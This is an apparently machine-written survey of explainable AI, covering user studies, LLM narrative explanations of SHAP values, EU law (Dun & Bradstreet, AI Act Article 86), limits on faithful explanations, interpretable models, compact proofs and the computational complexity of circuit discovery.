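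Expertise may help people check explanations too. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance* that explanations helped factory workers inspect electronics and radiologists read chest X-rays. They argue that an explanation lets people compare a prediction with what they know about the field. Radiologists know what a lung lesion looks like, so they can see when a heat map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, which most online participants can't do.

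Whether explanations seem to help also depends on what a study measures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a barely significant result. But people overruled 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not significant. If the study had reported only accuracy, explanations would have seemed to make people better at judging the advice.

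Results in medicine are more positive, but some of the benefit may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. Most of the studies compared doctors before and after they received help, which can mix the two effects. Digital Health Insights describes a study of clinicians in which accuracy improved by 17.7% with a language model's explanations and by 25.8% with the basic prediction alone. That difference wasn't significant, but a before-and-after comparison would have made the explanations look helpful.

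*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. This helps when choosing a system but less when deciding about a particular patient, because clinicians often couldn't reliably tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one.

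### Turning numbers into stories

Few people outside the field can interpret a list of Shapley values, so researchers have started using language models to turn them into stories. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A program computes the SHAP values for a prediction and gives the largest to a language model, which writes a short account of how the corresponding features led to the prediction.

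In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) reported that over 90% of the general audience they surveyed found explanations written as stories convincing. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary of the version published in 2025, the stories also greatly improved people's scores on objective tests of whether they understood the model's reasoning, but didn't change how often people agreed with its decisions.

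This is a success if the aim is to understand the model. The lack of change in agreement isn't a failure either, since someone who understands a model better may have no reason to agree with it more often. Measuring agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether the stories improve decisions.

A story can also add claims that aren't based on the numbers. For the lending model, income has a Shapley value of 11/24 for an applicant with all three features. A language model might write, "Your steady income reassured the bank that you could keep up the repayments." That is a sensible reason to care about income, but the lending model contains nothing about repayments. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes using a second language model to extract a story's claims so a program can compare them with the SHAP values. This catches a feature with the wrong sign, but not an added assumption like the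 one about repayments, because the SHAP values contain nothing to compare it with.

### Evidence and attention

People can also check an AI's answer without knowing how the AI reached it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open two documents that the AI had used, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

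Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of decisions and the explanations in 51.8%. The second figure includes the third group, whose "explanation" only restated the verdict and the score. That group said they had used it in about a third of their decisions, while the two groups with real explanations said they had used them in about 60%.

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people accepted the AI's verdict. Overall, they accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. But people read less when they had an explanation. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. An explanation saves time, but people may rely on it instead of doing the check that would expose a mistake. Warren and colleagues chose the documents and told participants to treat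 them as reasonably reliable, so the results may not apply to sources that people find for themselves.

People don't always read the explanations. Spillner and colleagues asked participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who saw it didn't follow it. The AI had agreed with their first choice in all these cases, so they had little reason to read on. The AI's suggestions still helped. Across all groups, including the one that saw no explanations, 65.5% of first choices and 72.3% of final choices were correct.

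### Accounts that people prefer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility to people and utility as separate qualities, and an explanation can have any of them without the others. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a study of fake-review detection, gives up faithfulness to improve plausibility and utility.

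The researchers interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake review. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and a motive to deceive. The researchers built these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and explained the result in the same terms. They state that they did not intend the instructions to reproduce the classifier's internal logic.

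In one study, 166 people saw written explanations beside a more traditional kind, which highlights the words that most influenced a classifier. Participants found the written explanations easier to understand, more satisfying, more persuasive and more helpful for making decisions.

The comparison can't show that people decided better, because it collected ratings instead of testing decisions. The two kinds of explanation also came from different classifiers. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so participants never saw a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, where an unfaithful explanation does the most harm.

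The researchers argue that formal faithfulness is "neither a necessary nor a sufficient condition for effective sense-making". They are right that it isn't sufficient, since the highlighted words were harder to understand. It may also be unnecessary for helping shoppers think about reviews, because a list of warning signs would do that without a classifier. But faithfulness is necessary for judging the classifier. If the highlights show that a classifier relies on words no sensible person would consider, people have good reason to distrust it. An explanation written to match people's own reasoning would hide the problem.

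### What EU law owes a person

People who want to contest a decision need to know how the company made it. When a company makes a decision about someone by purely automated means, and the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025.

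A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's finances as inadequate in an automated assessment. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and the agency objected that explaining it would reveal trade secrets.

The Court ruled that the agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because people couldn't understand them. So a company can't meet this duty by supplying a network's full list of weights, even though Erasmus and his co-authors count such a list as an explanation.

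The Court thus puts intelligibility ahead of technical completeness but still requires accuracy. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an account that merely sounds reasonable, such as one built from customers' own ideas about creditworthiness. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A lender could give a counterfactual explanation such as "If you had had a guarantor, we would have approved your loan." The Court didn't require lenders to find the smallest such change, which can be intractable. US credit notices list the main reasons for a refusal but needn't include what would have reversed it.

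If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't set a blanket rule excluding such information.

The GDPR right leaves a gap when a person makes the final decision with an AI's help. The Court narrowed that gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, in areas such as credit, hiring and education. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies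 only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the systems that Article 86 covers. The proposal wouldn't postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter, but it would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. That makes it unclear what people could demand under Article 86 in the meantime.

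## Can an explanation be both short and complete?

The EU's Court of Justice wants explanations of automated decisions to be concise and doesn't ask for every step. Some loss of detail may be unavoidable anyway. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful to the AI.

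### The four-way theorem

Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness. A short explanation may still be unreadable, but nobody can interpret one that is too long to read, so it is enough to prove that no short one exists. They define the other three conditions as follows:

- *Performance.* Perplexity is one divided by the probability that the model gives to the correct output. If that probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8 and its logarithm is 3 bits. Good models have a low log-perplexity.
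- *Complexity of the environment.* The Kolmogorov complexity of an output y given an input x, or C(y | x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. For a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results.
- *Complete faithfulness.* An explanation of what a model does with input x is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to compute the model's probability for every possible output, to any precision.

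For every model, up to logarithmic terms and a constant,

length of a completely faithful explanation + log-perplexity ≥ C(y | x).

The same inequality holds for the averages over all inputs and outputs.

The proof uses the explanation to build a code for the model's outputs. Someone who has the explanation can work out how probable each output is under the model. They can then give shorter codes to more probable outputs, as Morse code does with common letters, so that the code for y has about as many bits as the log-perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to reconstruct y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that prints y.

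Suppose someone asks a model for the first 300 digits in a published table of random digits. The digits have no pattern, and each carries log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits, so the complexity of the answer is about 997 bits.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Minimum length of a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all 300 digits | 0 bits | About 997 bits |
| Knows the first 150 and guesses the rest | 498 bits | About 498 bits |
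| Guesses every digit | 997 bits | Close to 0 |

The logarithmic terms lower these minimums by up to 20 bits. "Every digit is equally likely" is a complete explanation of the model that guesses. No explanation that short is complete for the model that has learned the table, because any complete explanation of its answer has to contain the digits in some form.

The constant depends on the program that reads the explanations. If that program already contained the table, "It recites the table" would be a complete explanation. People also bring knowledge to the explanations they read, and the constant in the theorem covers all such prior knowledge.

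### How much does the theorem rule out?

At seven bits per character, 997 bits is only 142 characters of text. An output's complexity can be only slightly greater than its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. So for a single prompt, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer itself. A 500-word answer is about 20,000 bits and takes about two minutes to read.

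It usually requires far less. English text compresses well, and an open question has many acceptable answers, so even an ideal model has a high log-perplexity, which accounts for most of the complexity. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the inequality would imply nothing about length if they replaced complexity with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. They show that complexity can be much higher than entropy with a case like the table of digits, where the only correct output has no pattern.

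A global explanation has to cover every prompt, so it can be much longer. Suppose a model knows a million unrelated six-digit catalogue numbers. If we treat the million questions as one long input, the theorem requires an explanation of about 20 million bits. Reading that much would take more than 40 hours at the speed Suzuki and Wang assume, and nobody could memorise it. The record they cite for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits. A complete account of a large language model is surely too long for anyone to learn, because nobody can shorten a list of unrelated facts very much without losing some of them.

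Suzuki and Wang also point to the size of the models. Seven billion weights stored at four bits each take up 28 billion bits, which would take a person about seven years to read nonstop. But a model's size doesn't show that every complete explanation of it is that long.

The theorem ignores computing time, which can make explanations look easier to use than they are. Consider a perfect chess program and the explanation "It searches every continuation to the end of the game and plays the best move." With a rule for ties, this explanation is short and completely faithful, but it is useless for predicting the program's opening move because no computer could finish the search. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to later research.

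The theorem also covers only *complete* faithfulness, so it doesn't apply to an explanation that is wrong about one output in a trillion. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) also considers approximate explanations. Rao starts by observing that an explanation shorter than the shortest program for a model must disagree with the model somewhere, since otherwise it would itself be a shorter program for that model. If the model's output never changes abruptly, the length needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input features, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Local explanations can be much simpler than global ones.

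Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their conclusion seems right for chatbots and image generators. But a regulator can't use the theorem to determine how incomplete an explanation may be, or which omissions are harmless.

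### Do readable models predict as well?

The theorem does not apply to tasks that are simple enough. The lending formula, for example, is short and completely explains the lending model. Cynthia Rudin thinks a great many real tasks allow similarly short and complete explanations, including some for which companies use opaque models.

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder. Breiman also thought that accurate models generally had to be complicated. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that the Rashomon effect undermines this view, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

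*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric version of this argument. Every possible model is a point in a space, and models that behave alike are close together. The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower one that behaves almost the same. If the region of good models contains a ball of radius δ, some simple model lies within δ of the ball's centre. That model is inside the region, so it is good too. The more separate balls fit into the region, the more good simple models there are.

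They argue that the region is wide when outcomes are noisy. For example, whether a borrower defaults depends partly on illnesses and job losses that nobody can predict from an application form. Flexible models tend to fit chance patterns in such training data, so analysts use simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. In terms of Suzuki and Wang's theorem, the unpredictable part of the outcome adds to every model's log-perplexity, and an explanation doesn't have to account for it.

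Rudin and colleagues' main example is a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining opaque models. The task is to predict defaults from 23 features. They compare models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. A readable model that adds up risk scores had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.792 for an eight-layer neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. These differences are smaller than the variation between test sets. A program also found a single decision tree with seven end points in 8.1 seconds. That tree was right about 72% of the time, as were the neural network and the boosted trees.

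The good models relied on different features, as Breiman's observation suggests. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's loss by only 1%.

More recent comparisons on tables of data are mixed:

- *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) supports Rudin. A readable additive model scored 0.8430, and the best opaque models scored 0.8439 and 0.8440. The readable model needed 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while the top scorer needed more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.
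- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a real cost. The opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and the readable one 0.900, so the opaque model ranked about 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. A predictor built from explanations of the opaque model came close to matching it, which counts against Rudin's low opinion of post hoc explanations.
- *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network designed to be interpretable. It beat standard readable models on nearly all its datasets, so those models had missed something. It matched XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, on two datasets and was slightly behind on four.

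So readable models seem to lose little or no accuracy on noisy tabular data, and a lender could sensibly try one first. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter, though, to a bank with millions of customers. Finding a good readable model can also take longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, reports that models optimised to be sparse take significantly longer to train.

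Even a model labelled "readable" can be hard to interpret. Additive models are popular because people can plot the contribution of each feature or pair of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the plots for pairs are often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what is known about the field. Koike replaced them with simple bell-shaped surfaces. On six benchmarks, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and approached the accuracy of those with irregular pairs.

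Readable models have no comparable record with images or language, and Rudin accepts that enormous networks dominate both. Her explanation is that these tasks aren't noisy, since a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair. This works for images but is doubtful for language, because the next word is often unpredictable, yet larger networks have predicted it much better than simple models. Whether a simple model is good enough therefore depends on how much there is to learn apart from the noise, which in language is a great deal, as well as on the noise itself.

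### Turning an explanation into a proof

When no readable model is adequate, it would help to know how much an incomplete explanation misses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by turning explanations of a network into proofs of a lower bound on its accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers differed only in their random starting points and were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is extremely long and requires no understanding of the network.

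The researchers examined the network's internals and found that it attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

A proof can use this account to avoid checking most of the inputs. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain simpler lists derived from a full list, each containing at most three different numbers, it is also right on the full list. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof uses the worst case. The resulting lower bound on accuracy therefore holds even if the explanation is poor, though the bound will then be low.

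They wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table shows four of the strategies, with proof length measured by the amount of computation.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths, and the unimportance of order | 34 million | 95.31% |
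| The whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole explanation, without a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees. The first step cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step cut the computation by only a further factor of 16 but lowered the guarantee by another 25 points.

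The last row shows how much depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Two parts of the network may depend on the same input number. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately may assume that this number is 3 in one part and 60 in the other, though it can only have one value at a time. The correction removes much of this error with hardly any extra computation.

Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same length. Some of the shorter proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. This is nearly true, because the main pattern in the relevant table of weights was on average about 620 times as strong as the next one. Networks that fit this description more closely tended to get better guarantees. The relationship was clearest for one family of proofs, where closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

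A loose guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is bad. The networks contain small irregularities that seem to have no structure and do little harm in practice. A proof that can't rule out the worst combination of them has to allow for it, and these allowances multiply from one part of the network to the next. In one case, the allowance was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest future methods might use weaker arguments, about typical cases instead of the worst case.

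### How far compact proofs have scaled

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to the two incompatible explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite. Both explanations concern networks that learn the rules for combining shuffles of four or five objects. The researchers turned their own explanation and earlier ones into proofs to compare them by their guarantees and the computation needed. They argue that the earlier explanations don't fully account for what the networks do.

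Researchers still had to write each proof by hand for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in several layers of a network using one shared dictionary of features. The researchers tried it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, and got a meaningful guarantee only within a single block of a layer, not for the whole model.

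The main obstacle was that the proof treats features one at a time, but features interact. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each internal unit accounted for only 30% of the total feature activity there. Penalising interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the network's activity. Concentrating the activity further made the reconstruction worse.

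A related approach proves how closely an explanation follows part of a model, rather than proving accuracy. Researchers often describe a language model's layers using simpler stand-in networks, such as sparse autoencoders. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compute a guaranteed limit on the difference between the stand-in and the original layer. The limit holds for a whole region of inputs around a sentence, including versions with synonyms swapped in.

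Ladner and Althoff then retrained a stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, to make this limit smaller. The limit fell by about 90%, and the number of features active at once fell by 81%, to an average of 13.9. The description of that layer became both shorter and more faithful, so the original stand-in was far from the point where improving one means worsening the other. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would survive a change of wording. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym. Their verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so the limits apply to one layer at a time.

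## How hard is it to find the parts of a network behind a behaviour?

Gross and colleagues could examine every part of their networks because the networks were tiny. In a larger network, researchers first have to find the set of parts, called a *circuit*, that produces the behaviour they want to explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to a 2020 research programme that described networks as readable features connected by understandable algorithms.

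The parts can be single neurons or larger units. In a language model, they are usually attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Some researchers select connections between parts instead of the parts.

### Swapping activations

Most methods build on *activation patching*. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part outputs. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe three runs of the model, which are steps 2 to 4 of a typical search:

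1. Choose a behaviour and some inputs that show it.
2. Run the model on one of these inputs and record every part's activation.
3. Run it on an altered input that lacks the information the behaviour depends on, and record the activations again.
4. Run it on the original input once more, but give one part its activation from the altered input.
5. If the output changes, keep that part. If the output hardly changes, remove the part and try the next one.

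The two-check lending program, which checks for collateral or a guarantor and then for an income, shows why the choice of altered input matters. Suppose the original applicant has all three. If the altered applicant has only an income, swapping in the first check's activation from the altered run changes it from yes to no. The program then refuses the loan, so the check stays in the circuit. If the altered applicant lacks only the collateral, the activation is still yes because the guarantor is enough. The swap then changes nothing, and the check seems irrelevant.

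Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Critics call zero arbitrary because a part may never output zero in normal use. An average can be just as artificial. The check for collateral or a guarantor averages 0.75 over all eight applicants, but it only ever outputs 0 or 1. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller and others found that such seemingly insignificant choices can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score, so the score partly reflects the researcher's method.

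A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly researchers remove everything outside it. A circuit may include only one of an attention head's outgoing connections, yet many studies test it with all of that head's connections in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Four meanings of "smallest circuit"

The whole network always reproduces its own behaviour, so researchers look for small circuits. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network to separate four meanings of "smallest". It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

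- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂.
- v₆ outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network applies XOR to all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs when the missing nodes are set to 0.

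| Meaning | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one node whose removal breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

In the example for quasi-minimality, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal, which is stronger than the example needs. The full network is a better example, because removing v₁ changes its output but removing v₆ doesn't.

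A locally minimal circuit, from which no single node can be removed, may still be larger than necessary. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal, but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together because they cancel out. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a similar problem affects the criteria from a well-known study of GPT-2. A circuit can meet the criteria for faithfulness, completeness and minimality even though a smaller circuit also meets them.

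The replacement value also changes which circuit is smallest. If missing nodes count as 1 instead of 0, v₁ alone fails, because five missing nodes, an odd number, reverse the output. There are then five smallest circuits, each with two nodes. One consists of v₁ and v₆, although v₆ carries no information.

### How many checks each search takes

Every search must repeatedly check whether a candidate circuit is faithful. The table gives the number of checks for a network with n parts and for the 72-part network from one of Hadad and colleagues' experiments.

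| Search | What it finds | Checks | With 72 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 7 |
| One pass through the parts | A quasi-minimal circuit at some point along the way | n | 72 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | A locally minimal circuit | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 2,628 |
| Trying every circuit | A cardinally minimal circuit | 2ⁿ | About 5 × 10²¹ |

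The binary search puts the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, it removes more. Otherwise, it removes fewer. It continues until it finds a part whose removal breaks the circuit. In the toy network, removing nodes from v₆ downwards gives v₁, v₂ and v₃ after two checks. Removing them from v₁ upwards gives the whole network, since the network already fails without v₁.

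The single pass is the greedy method from the search for sufficient reasons. It works there because adding a feature never breaks a guarantee, but adding a part to a circuit can make the circuit unfaithful. In the toy network, v₁ is faithful on its own but not together with v₂. A pass that starts with v₁ removes only v₆ and leaves five nodes when one would be enough, and repeating the pass doesn't help.

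Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test makes a single pass reliable again. A circuit must match the network on every input in a region, for every combination of activations the missing parts could have on those inputs. The combinations must include those in which different missing parts take their activations from different inputs. Adding parts to a circuit that passes this test never makes it fail, so n checks are enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

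Free mixing is a strong assumption because the parts of a network respond to the same input. In the toy network, v₂ and v₃ always agree. If they and the other nodes could vary independently, missing nodes would no longer cancel out, and the only subset-minimal circuit would be v₁ to v₅. So the stricter test makes the search easier but can rule out the shortest explanations.

To find the smallest circuit under the stricter test, Hadad and colleagues look for *blocking sets*, groups of parts whose removal breaks the full network. A faithful circuit needs at least one part from every blocking set, and the smallest circuit is the smallest selection of parts that does this. Finding that selection is NP-hard, but modern solvers often manage it. The bigger problem is that there can be a huge number of blocking sets, but using only the small ones still gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. For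 a network with 31 neurons, the researchers considered the 4,991 sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from the single pass matched this bound, so no smaller ones exist.

### Which circuit problems are tractable?

Trying every circuit is slow, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the problem have no fast algorithm, under the usual assumptions about complexity classes. Their results cover multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks, and treat each neuron as a part. A *sufficient circuit* is one that reproduces the network's output on its own.

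| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons include at least one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
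| How many sufficient circuits with at most k neurons are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | P | Open |

One run of a proposed circuit is enough to check it on a given input, so the single-input problem is in NP. Checking that a circuit works on all inputs is much harder. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits often look faithful on the researchers' test data and then fail on other inputs.

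Shallow networks don't make these problems easier. Fast approximation algorithms can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as we like in percentage terms. This doesn't by itself rule out a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice as large as necessary. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out three kinds of algorithm that are usually right or usually fast.

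Some useful questions are still feasible to answer. A program can quickly find neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another. If researchers suspect only a few neurons, they can quickly check whether removing any of them would change the output for a given input, because the work grows steeply only with the number of suspects. If a problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

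ACDC, a popular program, goes through a network's connections one at a time and removes each one whose removal hardly changes the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it still gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which contain a part that matters but may also contain many unnecessary ones.

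Like the results about features, these theorems describe worst cases, and trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this, because search programs often find circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. The programs could also be finding such circuits because they are poor at searching.

### Certifying a circuit

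Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so it may fail on an input that differs slightly from all of them. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to try to prove that, for every input in a region around some chosen images, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's. Their search removes a part only if the proof succeeds.

They compared this method with an ordinary search that tested the same tolerance only on the chosen images. Both searches set missing parts to zero. Each circuit explained the network's behaviour on three images, and the table gives averages over at least 100 circuits. The last network steers an aircraft along a runway. The parts in the other image networks are filters, which detect local patterns.

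| Task | Parts in network | Parts in circuit, sampled | Parts in circuit, certified | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

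All the certified circuits held throughout the region, as the method guarantees. Certification therefore removed a common fault and made the circuits modestly larger, but it took thousands of times as long as the ordinary search, which took about a third of a second or less.

A second experiment certified circuits against changes in the replacement values, letting the missing parts take any activations that the full network could produce from a region of inputs. Of the circuits found with zero or average values, only 33% to 63% stayed within the tolerance, depending on the task. Certified circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes each and were about the same size as the others.

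The pass rates are low partly because the test was strict. In the main experiments, a circuit passed only if its score for the correct label stayed within a set distance of the network's score. When the researchers required only that the predicted digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, compared with 19.2% under the stricter test.

The size of the region matters even more. In the main digit experiment, each pixel value could change by up to 0.01. When it could change by up to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed. The certified circuits contained an average of 28.75 of the network's 31 neurons, so they hardly narrowed down which parts matter.

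These networks are also much smaller than large language models. The digit network has 10,479 learned numbers, and the largest of the four, which classifies traffic signs, has about 273,000. The largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied has 1.4 billion, over 5,000 times as many as the traffic-sign network, and it is small for a language model. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and they list transformers among the major challenges.

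### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even an unlimited search may find more than one answer. In the toy network, {v₂, v₄}, {v₂, v₅}, {v₃, v₄} and {v₃, v₅} are all subset-minimal circuits. Statisticians would say that the explanation is not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one answer meets the criteria.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of very small networks to test how often more than one fits. In one network trained to compute XOR, they found 85 circuits that each compute it perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. One reason there are so many is that activations are numbers with no fixed meaning. For example, a neuron that computes AND when we read its high value as "yes" computes the opposite when we read that value as "no".

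They also tried the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it inside the network. Several algorithms fitted, each in more than one place. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. A test on handwritten digits produced 3,209 valid circuits.

One response is to add a rule for choosing between explanations. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the most concise one that is faithful enough. This would rule out many candidates, but it can still leave several that are equally concise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a network in which two nodes, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is A OR B. If missing nodes are set to 0, either node alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and the two circuits are the same size.

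It does help to change a single node and see how the network responds. If we set A to 0, the real network still gives the right output because B takes over. A circuit that contains only A then outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever the input is 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every such test. The longer explanation is better here because it includes the backup node.

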